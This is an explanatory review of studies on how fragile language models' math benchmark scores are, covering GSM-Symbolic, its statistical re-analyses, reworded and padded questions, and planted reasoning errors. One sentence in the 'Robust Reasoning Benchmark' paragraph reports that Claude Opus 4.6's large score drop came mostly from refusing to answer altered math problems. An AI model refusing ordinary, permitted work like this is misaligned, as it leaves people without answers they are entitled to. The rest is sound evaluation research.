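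Scores can be stable even when the checker is wrong. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro required an exact match after removing LaTeX commands and minor differences in notation. If such a checker rejects the same correct answers under every prompt, the score will be stable but too low.

These experiments suggest that Hua and colleagues are right about many of the largest swings on multiple-choice tests, but that prompts can still affect how well a model does the mathematics. The effect is small when an instruction-tuned model is given a paraphrase, and can be large when a base model is given a different kind of prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) also treat sensitivity as a real weakness of models, arguing that clean benchmarks can overestimate performance because people's questions contain typos and unusual phrasing.

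### Small models and the requested format

Large models can also fail to produce the requested format, as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the larger Llama models did. Small models differ in how much difficulty they have with it. Hua and colleagues tested two older models of about 7 billion parameters with paraphrased prompts. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation across prompts.

| Model | Rule-based scoring | Language model as judge |
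|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37.1 ± 14.1 | 55.9 ± 1.8 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 61.3 ± 3.9 | 62.9 ± 1.0 |

Rule-based scoring lowered Llama-2's score by almost 19 points on average but Mistral's by less than 2. This made the gap between the models look like 24 points, compared with 7 when the judge scored them. These results come from general question answering rather than math, but a strict math checker could distort a comparison in the same way if only one of two models follows the required format.

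On hard questions, small reasoning models can also loop until they hit the token limit, before writing a final answer. A strict checker marks such an attempt wrong, but one that takes the last number in the output will use a number from the unfinished working. That number will rarely match an AIME answer, which can be any whole number up to 999. It is more likely to match on GSM8K, where many answers are small numbers that also appear in the working.

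## GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

Unlike most of the cases so far, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) changed the math problems themselves. The researchers tested 25 language models on GSM8K questions with new names and numbers, and 22 scored lower than on the original questions. The researchers took this as a sign that language models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning. Two later re-analyses found that chance and the larger numbers in the new questions explain a good part of the decline, but not all of it.

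### One question and its variants

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. A program fills the blanks with random values from fixed ranges. In one of the original questions, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls came in the tube.

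The table shows the ranges that Mirzadeh and colleagues set for this template, with two variants. The Valeria variant is from the benchmark, and the Grace variant is an invented example that fits the ranges.

| | Original | Range in the template | Variant | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Sophie, nephew | lists of names and relatives | Valeria, nephew | Grace, cousin |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 71 | 12 |
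| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 47 | 64 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 30 | 25 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 238 | 221 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 200 | 90 | 120 |

All three versions are solved by adding the first three numbers and subtracting the sum from the total, but the variants have larger numbers. The template could never produce Sophie's question, because every question it generates has a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85.

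The benchmark has 50 variants of each of its 100 templates. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided these 5,000 questions into 50 sets, each with one variant of every template. They put eight worked examples before each question and used greedy decoding where they could. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 were open-weight, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four were from OpenAI.

| Model | 100 originals | Variants, average of 50 sets | Standard deviation between sets | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
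|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 3.5 | 10.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 3.0 | 22.3 |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0 | 74.0 | 3.5 | 20.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 3.4 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 2.9 | 18.6 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted both the drops and the spread between sets. Phi-3.5-mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst, although the sets differed only in names and numbers. When they changed only the names, the scores varied less and stayed closer to those on the original questions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation for the drops.

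### The irrelevant clause

The last column of the table shows results on GSM-NoOp, a harder test in which each question includes an extra statement that doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The small kiwis still count, so he has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five and answered 185.

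Every model lost many points on this test. The paper's abstract reports drops of up to 65%, measured in percentage points. Phi-3-mini fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%, losing almost four fifths of its correct answers. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 77.4%. Showing the models eight solved variants of the same question without the extra clause did little for the stronger open models but helped some weaker ones.

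From these results, Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models could not tell relevant information from irrelevant information and that their reasoning resembled sophisticated pattern matching. (Other researchers repeated the test on frontier models in 2026, which is a subject for the next section.)

Some of the clauses are less clearly irrelevant than the one about the small kiwis. Another question asks how much more 10 loaves of bread cost than 10 muffins, "if we plan to donate" three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The intended answer ignores the donation. But an "if" condition normally matters in a math problem, and a careful reader might wonder whether to leave out the donated items.

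A model might also do worse because the question is longer or contains another number. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) tests these possibilities separately. For each misleading clause, the researchers wrote a filler clause that used the same numbers only as description. The filler lowered scores about half as much as the misleading clause when models reasoned step by step, and about two thirds as much when they answered directly. Filler without numbers had no detectable effect. The drop is therefore not due to extra length. A large part of it comes from the stray number, and the rest comes from the instruction the clause seems to contain.

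### How much spread to expect

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov raised a statistical objection to the main experiment in ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025). They treat each answer as an independent draw with the same probability of success. If a model solves 80% of such questions, the standard error formula gives its scores on sets of 100 a standard deviation of

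√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04, or 4 points.

The models that score near 80% in the table have standard deviations of about 3 points, so their scores vary less than the formula predicts. Ivanova and colleagues conclude that the spread is unsurprising and does not show fragile reasoning.

The spread is smaller than 4 points because every set uses the same 100 templates, so differences in difficulty between templates do not add to it. Gemma2-9b-it's standard deviation of 3.0 points would result if the model had a 50% chance of answering each variant correctly on 36 of the templates, and was either always right or always wrong on each of the other 64.

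In a reply added to a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that this is itself the problem. They say that someone who understands a grade-school question should solve every version of it and someone who doesn't should fail every version, so the spread should be close to zero. They are right that the model is inconsistent on many templates, but inconsistency has several possible causes. A model that sets up the calculation correctly every time can still make an occasional mistake in adding, and the spread between sets doesn't distinguish this from a failure to understand the question.

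Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1's answer to the question about Valeria shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. The model first made an arithmetic mistake, adding 71, 47 and 30 to get 158 instead of 148. It then made a non-arithmetic mistake by subtracting the total of 238 from this sum, which gave −80, and wrote that the problem contained an error.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made questions harder by adding one or two clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on a phone bill. Phi-3.5-mini's score fell from 82.1% to 64.8% with one added clause and to 44.8% with two, while the standard deviation between sets rose from 3.4 to 5.4 and then 6.3. They interpreted the growing spread as a sign that pattern matching was becoming harder. Ivanova and colleagues point out that chance variation also grows as a score approaches 50%. This explains only part of the increase, since chance variation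 on 100 independent questions has a standard deviation of at most 5 points. The harder sets may have had fewer than 100 questions, or some of the model's errors may have occurred together.

### Which drops exceed chance?

The drops are uncertain mainly because the original score comes from just 100 questions with one wording each. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated that score as exact when they tested whether the 50 set scores differed from it. By this method, Gemma2-9b-it's average over the 50 sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, which makes its drop of 7.9 points look enormous. But a 95% interval for its original score, 87 correct answers out of 100, runs from about 79% to 92%, and its average on the variants, 79.1%, is just inside it.

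Ivanova and colleagues calculated such intervals for all 25 models and compared each model's two scores with Fisher's exact test, which is designed for counts of right and wrong answers. The scores differed significantly for only four models, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time.

| Model | 100 originals | 95% interval | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
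| Phi-2 | 53 | 43–62 | 41.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42 | 33–52 | 30.5 |
| Gemma-7b | 50 | 40–60 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 61 | 51–70 | 74.6 |

Llama-3-8B scored higher on the variants than on the original questions, which is odd if the variants are supposed to be harder. Its result and Gemma-7b's are probably errors in the original table. Both are base models, and each has the same score on the variants as its instruction-following version, down to the second decimal of the standard deviation, even though their scores on the original questions differ by 13 and 17 points. Someone seems to have entered one model's result in both rows of each pair. Three other pairs of Gemma models also share a score on the variants.

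That leaves Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. However, most of the other models also scored lower on the variants, and many small drops together can be evidence of a general decline. To test this, Ivanova and colleagues picked one model from each of seven families, because related models tend to make similar mistakes. The difference was barely significant with the largest model of each family (p = 0.047, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the variants were no harder) and not quite significant with the smallest (p = 0.078). On the questions with irrelevant clauses, the same tests gave a significant drop for every model and the lowest p-value possible with seven families.

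In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these statistical assumptions, but defend their own assumptions as better suited to studying reasoning. Fisher's test also has a weakness, because it treats the originals and the variants as unrelated sets of questions even though each variant comes from an original. Ivanova and colleagues could not use this link because they had no results for individual questions.

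### A mixed model with one term per question

A re-analysis from May 2026, since revised, does use it. The researchers ran 20 of the 21 open-weight models again, with the same questions and prompt, and analysed every answer with a mixed model. In the notation of statistical software, the model is

Correct ~ Variant + (1|Id)

"Correct" is whether an answer is right, "Variant" is whether the question is an original or a variant, and "Id" identifies the template. The term (1|Id) gives each template its own baseline difficulty. Written out, with p as the probability of a correct answer, the model is

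log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b × Variant + u_Id

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. "Variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. u_Id is positive for templates that are easy for the language model and negative for hard ones. The effect of interest is b, which is how much the odds change when a variant replaces the original. If the original wording gives the language model no advantage, the original question behaves like a fifty-first variant and b is zero.

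The analysis compares each original with its own variants, so differences in difficulty between templates do not obscure the result. It also treats the 50 variants of a template as related rather than as 50 independent questions.

The researchers report b as an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change. For phi-2 it is 0.23. If phi-2 solves an original with 80% probability, its odds are 4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.23 gives 0.92 to 1, a probability of 48%.

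Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse, and none did significantly better. The table gives these eight models' scores in the new runs. The last two columns show how much of the effect remained when the researchers fitted a second statistical model that accounts for the size of the numbers in the questions.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number size | Still significant |
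|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | yes |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | no |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | no |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | yes |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | yes |
| gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | no |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | no |

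The new runs support the suspicion about the original table. Gemma-7b, which the table showed losing 24 points, went from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama-3-8B, which it showed gaining 14 points, lost 8. The researchers found gaps of up to 27 points between their scores and the published ones, and they suspect that the model files have changed since 2024. But the largest gaps all involve base models whose published scores match those of their instruction-following versions, so a copying error is a simpler explanation.

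Eight of the 20 models' scores changed significantly, but 20 tests at the 5% level produce about one false positive on average, and only phi-2's change remained significant after correction for multiple testing. However, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. These results are not independent, since the models answered the same 100 original questions and many of the models are closely related. Still, a general decline of a few points is more plausible than separate effects in eight models and none in the other twelve.

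The models without a significant change do not form a distinct group. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 7.1 points and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 lost 6.7, about as much as several models in the table. Their 95% intervals for the odds ratio, 0.21 to 1.07 and 0.34 to 1.04, just include 1, which means no effect. Llama's interval also includes an effect as large as phi-2's, and Mistral's includes one almost as large as Phi-3.5-mini's. With only 100 original questions, a non-significant result often means that there is too little data to show whether accuracy changed.

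### Larger numbers

Some other templates, like the one about Sophie's toys, have larger numbers than their originals. The re-analysis compared all the whole numbers in the two sets of questions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The share of numbers below a given size differed between the sets by up to 12 percentage points (a test statistic of 0.12), far more than chance would produce. Mirzadeh and colleagues had examined the number of digits in the answers, and noted that three-digit answers were more common in the variants, but judged that overall the range had not increased significantly.

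Whether the difference in number ranges matters depends on how well a model calculates. Ivanova and colleagues had two models add numbers of different lengths and used the results to predict how often each would get all three operations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the prediction was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original, a gap of 4.5 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These figures come from a single template, probably one of the more extreme.

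Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations that Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions. On GSM8K, 98.9% were correct, compared with 98.3% on the variants. If a solution has three equations and any error makes the answer wrong, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, much less than the 7.9 points the model lost.

The mixed-model results are similarly varied. When the researchers allowed for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models, and they conclude that larger numbers account for half of the cases. But an effect can lose significance without shrinking much. On the mixed model's logarithmic scale, the effect shrank by about half for Phi-3.5-mini and by 40% for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, so number size seems to matter for these two. It shrank by only about a fifth for gemma-2b and gemma-7b-it, whose effects had been so close to the significance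 threshold that a small change was enough to make them non-significant.

The measure of number size is also rough. It covers only the whole numbers in the question and leaves out fractions, decimals and the difficulty of the operations. A long division and an easy addition can contain the same numbers, so the correction may miss some of the arithmetic difficulty.

### Three models with different problems

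To find out why the eight models got worse, the researchers repeated the test with four other prompt formats, each presenting the same eight worked examples in a different style. One gives short steps in plain English. Another lists the known quantities with labels before the calculation. The other two ask for a Python function, with or without such labels, and a computer runs the function to get the answer. The table shows three of the models' scores on originals and variants.

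| Format | phi-2 | gemma-2b | Meta-Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original format | 60.0 → 39.7 | 19.0 → 12.0 | 55.0 → 47.4 |
| Short steps | 45.0 → 37.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 21.0 → 16.6 |
| Labelled quantities | 63.0 → 46.0 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 16.0 → 13.2 |
| Python | 63.0 → 66.6 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 48.0 → 55.1 |
| Python with labels | 66.0 → 63.8 | 16.0 → 13.4 | 49.0 → 49.9 |

Phi-2 seems to have trouble with arithmetic. When it wrote a function and left the calculation to the computer, its score on the variants rose by 24 to 27 points, while its score on the originals rose by only 3 to 6. Labelling the quantities did not close the gap. Phi-2 can evidently turn most of these problems into the right operations, and the operations themselves go wrong when the numbers change. (It has other weaknesses too. Asked about a car hired from 3 PM to 9 PM, it kept doubling the hourly price past the fortieth hour.)

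The researchers suggest that gemma-2b loses track of which number belongs to which object. Its drop from the original questions to the variants was large with short steps and disappeared when the format made it list the quantities first. The scores support this explanation only in part. The gap closed mostly because gemma-2b did worse on the originals, where it fell from 21 to 12 correct answers. It gained only 3.6 points on the variants. With so few correct answers, a few questions can change the result.

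Meta-Llama-3-8B was not sensitive to number size. Its scores collapsed in both plain-English formats, on both originals and variants, and many of its answers were empty. The researchers compare this to a person doing two tasks at once, in this case following an unfamiliar format and solving the problem. A simpler possible cause is how the prompts end. The original prompt ends with the opening words of a solution, "Let's think step by step", whereas the new ones end with only "A:". Meta-Llama-3-8B is a base model, and it may be as sensitive to the text around a question as Qwen2.5-Math was.

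For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, the researchers found no explanation except that the models had learned patterns from their training data. They reached this conclusion by eliminating other explanations, so it depends on how well those were measured.

The drop was not significant in any of the four new formats for five of the eight models: gemma-2-9b, Mathstral-7B, Meta-Llama-3-8B, gemma-7b-it and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Their average drop shrank from 7.8 points in the original format to 1.1 points in the others, so a loss of statistical power doesn't fully explain the change. However, part of the change may be a selection effect, like that from reporting the best of several runs. The researchers chose the eight models because their drops were significant in the original format, and chance had probably exaggerated some of those drops. Testing the other twelve models in the new formats would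 show how large this effect is.

### Corrected templates and newer models

The re-analysis covers only the older models from the 2024 paper. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues (2026) tested newer open-weight models, including Qwen3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, on corrected versions of the templates in 15 languages. Some of the original questions were ambiguous. One asked how much more likely one dice result was than another. The answer could be 200 percent or 25 percentage points, so a model that gave the unintended one would not have made a reasoning mistake.

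Across all languages, scores were still 3.1 points lower on the variants than on the originals. The drop was 5.5 points in Russian and 1.7 points in English, where the 95% interval ran from −0.6 to 4.0, so there may be no decline in English. The English figure is well below the average drop of 5.3 points in the re-analysis of the older models. But the templates, the prompt and the models all changed between the two studies, so the improvement may not be due to the models alone.

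More variants of each template would barely make such measurements more precise. In this study, one model's score in one language has a standard error of 2.3 points with 100 templates and 20 variants of each. Enevoldsen and colleagues calculate that even unlimited variants would reduce this error by only about 3%, because 93% of the variance comes from differences between templates. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. Comparing scores with those on the original questions also requires more templates, because each template has only one original. GSM-Symbolic's 5,000 questions come from 100 originals, which are too few to detect a drop of a few points in one small model.

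## Small and large models on the same reworded problems

The open-weight models in the GSM-Symbolic study had at most 27 billion parameters, so their score drops alone cannot show whether small size makes a model sensitive to changed questions. Testing this requires giving small and large models the same questions before and after the change.

Small models could lose more points because they make more errors at each step. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 0.98⁵, or 90%, of five-step problems. If a change in the question doubles its error rate at each step, that falls to 0.96⁵, or 82%. Small models may also be worse at arithmetic, which should matter mainly when the change brings in new numbers. Alternatively, large models may be just as sensitive but score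 so close to 100% on easy benchmarks that the effect barely shows. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, doubling its error rate lowers its score on five-step problems only from 99.5% to 99.0%.

### Swapped names and rewritten amounts

Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, paired 677 GSM8K questions with reworded versions that have the same meaning. They changed the names in 341 of the reworded versions and wrote amounts differently in the other 336, such as "5 dollars" for "$5" or "60 percent" for "60%". Three models answered both versions with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of all pairs in which each model got the original right and the reworded version wrong.

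| Model | Names replaced | Amounts rewritten | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 27.3% | 63.1% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 43.8% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.2% | 39.6% | 28.8% |

These rates overstate the harm because they leave out questions that a model first got wrong and then got right. Suppose a model has an even chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the rewording makes none of them harder. On average, 25 answers will go from right to wrong and 25 from wrong to right. The flip rate is 25%, but the score stays at about 50%. *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) reports this pattern for harmless rewordings, which changed individual answers in both directions but lowered average accuracy only slightly.

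Still, a harmless change would produce a flip rate of at most 25% on average, and all three models exceed that over the full set of pairs. The evidence of harm is clearest for Mistral on problems with rewritten amounts. It must have solved at least 63.1% of the originals and at most 36.9% of the new versions, so its accuracy fell by at least 26 points. That is a surprisingly large drop for writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". The answer checker may be partly responsible, if the new wording led the model to add a unit that the checker did not accept.

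Han and colleagues also examined the models' internal states, which are computed in 28 or 32 successive layers. They converted the state after each layer into a prediction of the next token and compared the predictions for the two versions of each question. The predictions diverged about two layers earlier in pairs that flipped than in other pairs. For 60 flipped questions per model, they then copied internal states from the original question into the run on the new version, at the positions where the two differed. This restored the correct answer in 43 cases for Llama, three for Mistral and none for Qwen. Adding a general correction to the internal states repaired 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The three models therefore seem to fail in different ways despite being almost the same size. The test included no larger model, so the results do not show how size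 contributes.

### Rewording at equal starting scores

In *MathRobust-LV*, Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025) tested 34 models, from 0.6 billion parameters to the largest commercial ones. They chose 130 competition problems, half from the MATH collection and half from an online contest archive, and had two commercial models write four new versions of each. The new versions changed the story, wording and variable names but kept the numbers and the answer. In one problem, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12. In a new version, Alice has 16 rare first editions and Bob has 12 signed copies. Both lead to the same equation and the answer 5.

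The study did not match models by starting score, but its results include several close matches.

| Model | Parameters | Original | Reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.0 billion | 59.2 | 56.9 | −2.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 1.8 billion | 59.1 | 55.8 | −3.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1.8 billion | 58.4 | 48.9 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 4.0 billion | 75.3 | 72.5 | −2.8 |
| Claude Opus | undisclosed | 75.4 | 72.1 | −3.3 |
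| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 75.4 | 63.8 | −11.5 |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-7B | 7.6 billion | 83.1 | 82.1 | −0.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.6 billion | 83.1 | 81.5 | −1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 8.0 billion | 83.0 | 76.9 | −6.1 |

Among models with similar scores on the original problems, size does not predict how much accuracy drops on the reworded ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about as much as Claude Opus, and a 7-billion-parameter Nemotron model lost about as much as a model nine times its size.

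Kirtane and colleagues describe the drops as severe for smaller models, at 9 to 11 points, but only two models, OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B and R1-Distill-1.5B, dropped that much. The five smallest models in their main results lost 4.7 points on average, compared with 2.3 for the seven open-weight models of 30 billion parameters or more. Without those two, the other three small models lost an average of only 0.8 points. If run-to-run noise makes up about a third of the variance, as it did for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, each model's drop has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. The largest of the 34 results, a drop of 11.5 points, is hard to explain by chance alone, but chance probably exaggerated it.

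A high score can also hide sensitivity to rewording. On the MATH half of the test, Claude Opus scored 93.9% before rewording and 93.4% after. On the contest half, its score fell 6.1 points from 56.9%.

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) uses AIME questions to avoid scores near 100%. All the models it tested handled word substitutions fairly well. The large gaps between models appeared when the text was hard to read. With the text arranged in a vertical snake, Google's Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average across the 13 kinds of change, but mostly because it refused to answer, so even a very large drop doesn't necessarily reflect faulty reasoning.

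*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) had already found that robustness did not improve steadily with model size, although the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models did much better than the other GPT versions.

### Added sentences

The difference between small and large models is much clearer when the question contains extra sentences. Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, tested nine small open-weight models and four commercial ones on GSM8K questions with unrelated sentences inserted. Some of these sentences were facts without numbers, and others came from different GSM8K questions and contained numbers. The number of added sentences ranged from one to twice the number in the original question.

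The table shows results for the largest number of extra sentences. The last column gives the odds ratio for sentences with numbers. Unlike a drop in percentage points, an odds ratio accounts for different starting scores. If a change halves the odds, a model at 97% falls to 94%, while a model at 75% falls to 60%.

| Model | Original | Extra sentences without numbers | Extra sentences with numbers | Odds ratio |
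|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.4 | 96.7 | 93.9 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 95.6 | 93.1 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94.1 | 90.2 | 67.3 | 0.13 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 88.9 | 71.6 | 57.2 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-2-9b-it | 81.3 | 70.0 | 32.1 | 0.11 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 74.9 | 54.9 | 36.6 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 70.0 | 66.3 | 48.3 | 0.40 |
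| Gemma-2-2b-it | 63.5 | 39.6 | 12.0 | 0.08 |

The commercial models lost 3 to 4 points when the sentences contained numbers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct lost 26.8, although it started only about two points below GPT-4o. GPT-4o's closeness to 100% cannot explain that difference, because the Qwen model started almost as close. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 21.7 points and o3 lost 3.5, but their odds ratios are almost the same, so their different starting scores explain nearly all of the gap between them.

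The commercial models lost 5 to 10 points on AIME 2025, more than on GSM8K, but the extra sentences had no larger effect on the odds of a correct answer than they did on GSM8K. The odds ratios on AIME are between 0.53 and 0.67, and the scores fell further because they started further from 100%. These results also fit the explanation that high scores hide sensitivity, although Sun and colleagues conclude that harder problems make models more vulnerable. The figures are rough because they come from only 30 questions. The researchers left out the small models because they did so badly on AIME, so small and large models can't be compared on the harder exam.

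In each of the four families tested at two sizes, the smaller model lost 2 to 10 points more than the larger one. But models of similar size also differed widely. Gemma-2-9b-it lost 49 points, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost 22. Qwen2.5-Math is a specialist model, and its training on mathematics may have included few questions with irrelevant sentences, so the gap between it and GPT-4o could come from training as much as from size.

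Some of the lost points may not reflect faulty reasoning. One question asks how many of Scotland's 220 castles are unmanned ruins, and the extra sentences mention a payment plan and four people with paintball guns. The o3 model correctly found 44 such castles, then calculated the total payment and counted the guns. A checker that takes the last number as the answer would mark this response wrong.

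Sun and colleagues also removed the sentence that asks the question. The models still gave the expected answer to between 20% and 37% of the problems, which they take as a sign of memorisation. But many of the missing questions are easy to guess. If someone in a problem buys a house, repairs it and increases its value, the question is probably about profit. The effect is not specific to small models, since every model kept between 30% and 40% of its original correct answers.

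### Graded changes to the GSM-Symbolic questions

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, applied seven kinds of change, each at five levels, to the 100 original questions behind GSM-Symbolic. Four models answered the resulting 4,473 questions, and only Phi4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, was open-weight. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the unchanged questions and after four of the seven kinds of change. The percentages for changed questions give more weight to questions that changed more.

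| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Paraphrase | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Misspellings and other noise | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer context | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |

Golsefid defines collapse as a fall in accuracy to below 80% of a model's own starting score. Irrelevant sentences made GPT-4o-mini collapse at the lowest level, but phi4-mini did not collapse at any level. Misspellings made phi4-mini collapse at the second level and never made GPT-4o-mini collapse. No model collapsed under paraphrasing.

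Measuring each model against its own starting score makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the effect of starting higher or lower. Phi4-mini's starting score is also suspiciously low, 17 points below the 89.2% that Kirtane and colleagues measured for it on the GSM8K test set. If the wrong software settings or answer format lowered its score on the unchanged questions, the changes would appear less harmful than they were. OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4o-mini's size, so that model may not be much larger than phi4-mini.

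The small model, Phi4-mini, did better than the three commercial models at pointing out when a question rested on an impossible premise. It did so 47% of the time, while the commercial models did so only 7% to 8% of the time and usually calculated an answer anyway.

### The irrelevant clauses on frontier models

In March 2026, other researchers repeated GSM-Symbolic's irrelevant-clause test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write a new clause for each of 945 variants. The models again lost many points. GPT-5.5 then reviewed the clauses and judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. On those 117 variants, the models lost at most 2 points, and no drop was statistically distinguishable from zero.

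The researchers conclude that the models had mostly guessed reasonably when questions were unclear. One rejected clause reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total. But filtering with a strong language model may favor the clauses that strong models can most easily ignore. When Claude did the filtering instead, it accepted 36% of the clauses rather than 12%, but the remaining drops in score were still indistinguishable from zero.

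The test included no small open-weight models, so it does not show whether they would also recover on the filtered questions. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that some would not, because Qwen2.5-Math lost many points even though the added sentences were about entirely different subjects.

### Errors planted in the reasoning

The largest gap between small and large models comes from a test that leaves the question unchanged. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models a GSM8K question and the first part of a solution, and asked them to finish it. The partial solution was correct in one condition and contained a calculation error in another. The table shows the percentage of 100 problems that each model answered correctly.

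| Model | Correct start | Start with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| Ministral 8B | 98 | 69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 99 | 96 |

Apart from Ministral 3B, these models all started between 95% and 99%, so the comparison nearly controls for starting accuracy. Gemma 3 4B lost 56 points and Qwen3-235B lost only 3, a difference that a ceiling near 100% cannot explain.

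However, the test measures whether a model notices someone else's mistake, which is different from coping with a reworded question. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more, and then gives away half. The planted error is a total of 54 instead of 56. GPT-4o-mini accepted the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28. In a similar problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake and corrected it. This ability could also help a model recover from its own errors, so its score would depend less on a single unlucky step.

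Size mattered much less for other changes to the partial solution. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B lost no accuracy when the researchers added redundant remarks. This is consistent with the results for added sentences, because the remarks surrounded a correct solution, which in the published example already included the final answer.

### Arithmetic and uncertainty

Weak arithmetic explains some of the accuracy lost when a problem's numbers change. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) re-analyzed GSM-Symbolic in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* and found that larger numbers predicted lower accuracy for four of the eight models they examined closely. The number rose to six models with a different format for the worked examples. When the models wrote Python and a computer did the calculation, the effect was no longer significant for any of them.

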